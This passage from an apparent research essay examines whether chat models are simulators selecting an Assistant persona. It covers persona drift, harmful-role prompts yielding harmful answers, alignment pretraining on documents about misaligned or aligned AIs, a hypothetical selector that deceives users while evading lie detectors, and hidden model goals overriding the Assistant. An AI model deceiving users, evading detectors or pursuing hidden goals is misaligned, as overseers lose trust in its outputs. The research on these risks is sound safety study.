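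This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so many internal representations would probably survive it regardless of how the trained model used them. A model with goals of its own could still use the base model's representation of a consultant.

A model's position on the axis also changes during a conversation. The researchers simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant's usual position when users wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems or questioned the models about their own nature.

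The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, so much of what the researchers call persona drift may be a response to what the user has just said rather than a gradual slide. A pure predictor would behave this way too, since a confession or a philosophical challenge signals a different kind of dialogue.

Distance from the Assistant matters for safety. Prompts that assigned a harmful role got harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, while the same questions without a role got them 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. In a separate test on Qwen, harmful answers were more common after the model had played a role far from the Assistant. The role itself also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

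The researchers tried to keep Qwen and Llama in character by setting a minimum position on the axis. Whenever a model's activations fell below that minimum, the researchers added just enough of the Assistant direction to bring them back to it. This reduced harmful responses to the role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

### What a model reads about AI

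If a model infers what the Assistant is like from its training text, changing that text should change the Assistant. In a 2023 experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although this training included no examples of German responses.

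Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried this at the scale of pretraining. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

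| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios used to write the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When the prompt also included a system message with instructions to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time. The model trained on text about aligned AIs did so 9% of the time.

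Random choices would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the ordinary base model may have had only a weak preference. The good examples had a large effect, even in scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to other scenarios, and after post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay had doubted that talk about future alignment problems has a substantial effect on models. The results for the bad examples support that doubt, but removing discussion of AI improved the base model's choices.

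Pretraining on good examples didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment, so later fine-tuning can still displace a character that pretraining has made likely.

A character may also stay hidden until post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), one model trained on material about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. When pretraining ended, it scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after SFT linked the model's responses to that persona. This fits the idea of selection well, although SFT may also have taught some of the values directly.

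### Where pure prediction falls short

Marks and colleagues think strict conditioning is too strong a claim. They point to features that exist only in post-trained models. In a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, these made up less than 1% of features. Many concern refusals, false information in the prompt, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers of the chat template. The 1% figure doesn't measure how much post-training added, because a small share of features can have a large effect on behavior, just as changing a small share of tokens can redirect a whole response.

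The coin-flip experiment is also difficult to explain as strict conditioning. Evidence about the Assistant should affect the Assistant's turns, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the result that led to its preferred task even when that result was part of the user's message.

Diversity collapse raises a further problem. Conditioning only changes the weights in an average over speakers, so it can't make a response more likely than it already is for the speaker most inclined to give it. Suppose no speaker in the base model's repertoire would tell a certain joke more than 20% of the time. If the chat model tells it 90% of the time, training must have changed what a speaker says as well as who is speaking. Assuming a speaker who always tells that joke would avoid this conclusion, but conditioning on speakers that specific could produce almost any distribution, so it would explain nothing.

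The broader persona selection model avoids these problems by allowing post-training to change the character, but this also makes it harder to test. For example, no human in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools. Marks and colleagues say that the language model learns that the Assistant knows it.

Marks and colleagues explain strange behavior in a similar way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then apologized and corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and failed, as a writer given contradictory instructions might. That may be right, but if human-like behavior supports the theory and strange behavior only shows that the simulation is clumsy, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

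### A simulator, a selector or a model with its own goals

Marks and colleagues discuss several views of what underlies the Assistant. The clearest difference among three of them is where they place the goals that guide a chat model's output.

| View | Where the goals are | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral simulator, or "operating system" | In the characters | Goals change with the character, and text outside chats resembles a base model's |
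| Selector, or "router" | Partly in a simple mechanism that chooses the character | Each passage fits some character, but the switches between characters serve a goal that training rewarded |
| Model with its own goals, or "shoggoth", after a monster from horror fiction | In the model, which plays the Assistant | The same goals appear behind different characters and can override the Assistant's traits |

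A selector could deceive users without any character lying. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a knowledgeable speaker who lies. Or it could switch, only for questions about those Olympics, to a speaker whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is therefore honest in denying any knowledge of them. A detector trained on the internal signs of lying might miss the switch.

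The coin-flip result is consistent with both a simulator and a model with its own goals. Claude continued the bare request for a cat poem much as a base model would. This is evidence against the view that the model pursues its own goals in all its output, but not against the view that it has goals and rarely acts on them.

Together, the experiments fit the view that a chat model is still a simulator, that post-training has altered its main character, and that this character's traits have spread to other text the model produces. A selector is plausible wherever training rewards something no single character would do, such as adopting whatever manner best keeps each user engaged. None of this research gives clear evidence that the model has independent goals, though most of it wasn't designed to find them.

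### Does more reinforcement learning weaken the account?

Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect characters to persist after fine-tuning. Pretraining already produces a flexible way to model people who pursue goals, and adapting it is probably easier than building a new mechanism. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. Most post-training also rewards responses that a helpful, knowledgeable person might give.

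Long reinforcement learning runs could change this. In SFT, someone supplies text that a certain kind of speaker would write. *how does reinforcement learning affect models* describes this as steering a model away from a rude Larry and toward a helpful Bob or Alice, and questions whether reinforcement learning works the same way. A program that checks an answer gives it the same reward regardless of which character would have written it. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective favors the base model's characters either. AlphaZero became very good at pursuing a goal without any characters to draw on.

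Post-training now uses far more compute than pretraining, according to estimates in Lambert's talk, which makes this a practical question. Marks and colleagues expect larger post-training runs to create more room for behavior that doesn't come from a character. They also say that their account hadn't become a noticeably worse guide to model behavior during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist has the different impression that the Assistant has become less coherent as models have become more capable, but neither side offers a measurement.

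Binz and colleagues found that post-training made Qwen models worse at predicting people, and that this loss grew with each newer generation. The finding doesn't settle whether a chat model is still a text predictor playing one character, because a model could get worse at predicting others while still portraying a consistent Assistant.

Reinforcement learning might also gradually reshape the Assistant until it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text. What people know about human characters would then be a poor guide to its behavior, even though there would be no hidden agent behind the character. Newer pretraining text may counteract this drift because it includes a great deal of writing by and about earlier chat models, which gives each new base model more information about what an AI assistant is like.

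*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes a more direct test, asking how much of a chat model's behavior researchers can explain by questioning its base model. The persona selection model implies that they should be able to explain a lot. The paper applies the test to subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits through hidden signals in its output. Researchers could also apply it to versions of a model saved throughout a long reinforcement learning run. If the base model became a steadily worse guide to the later versions, the selection of a character from pretraining would explain less and less of their behavior.
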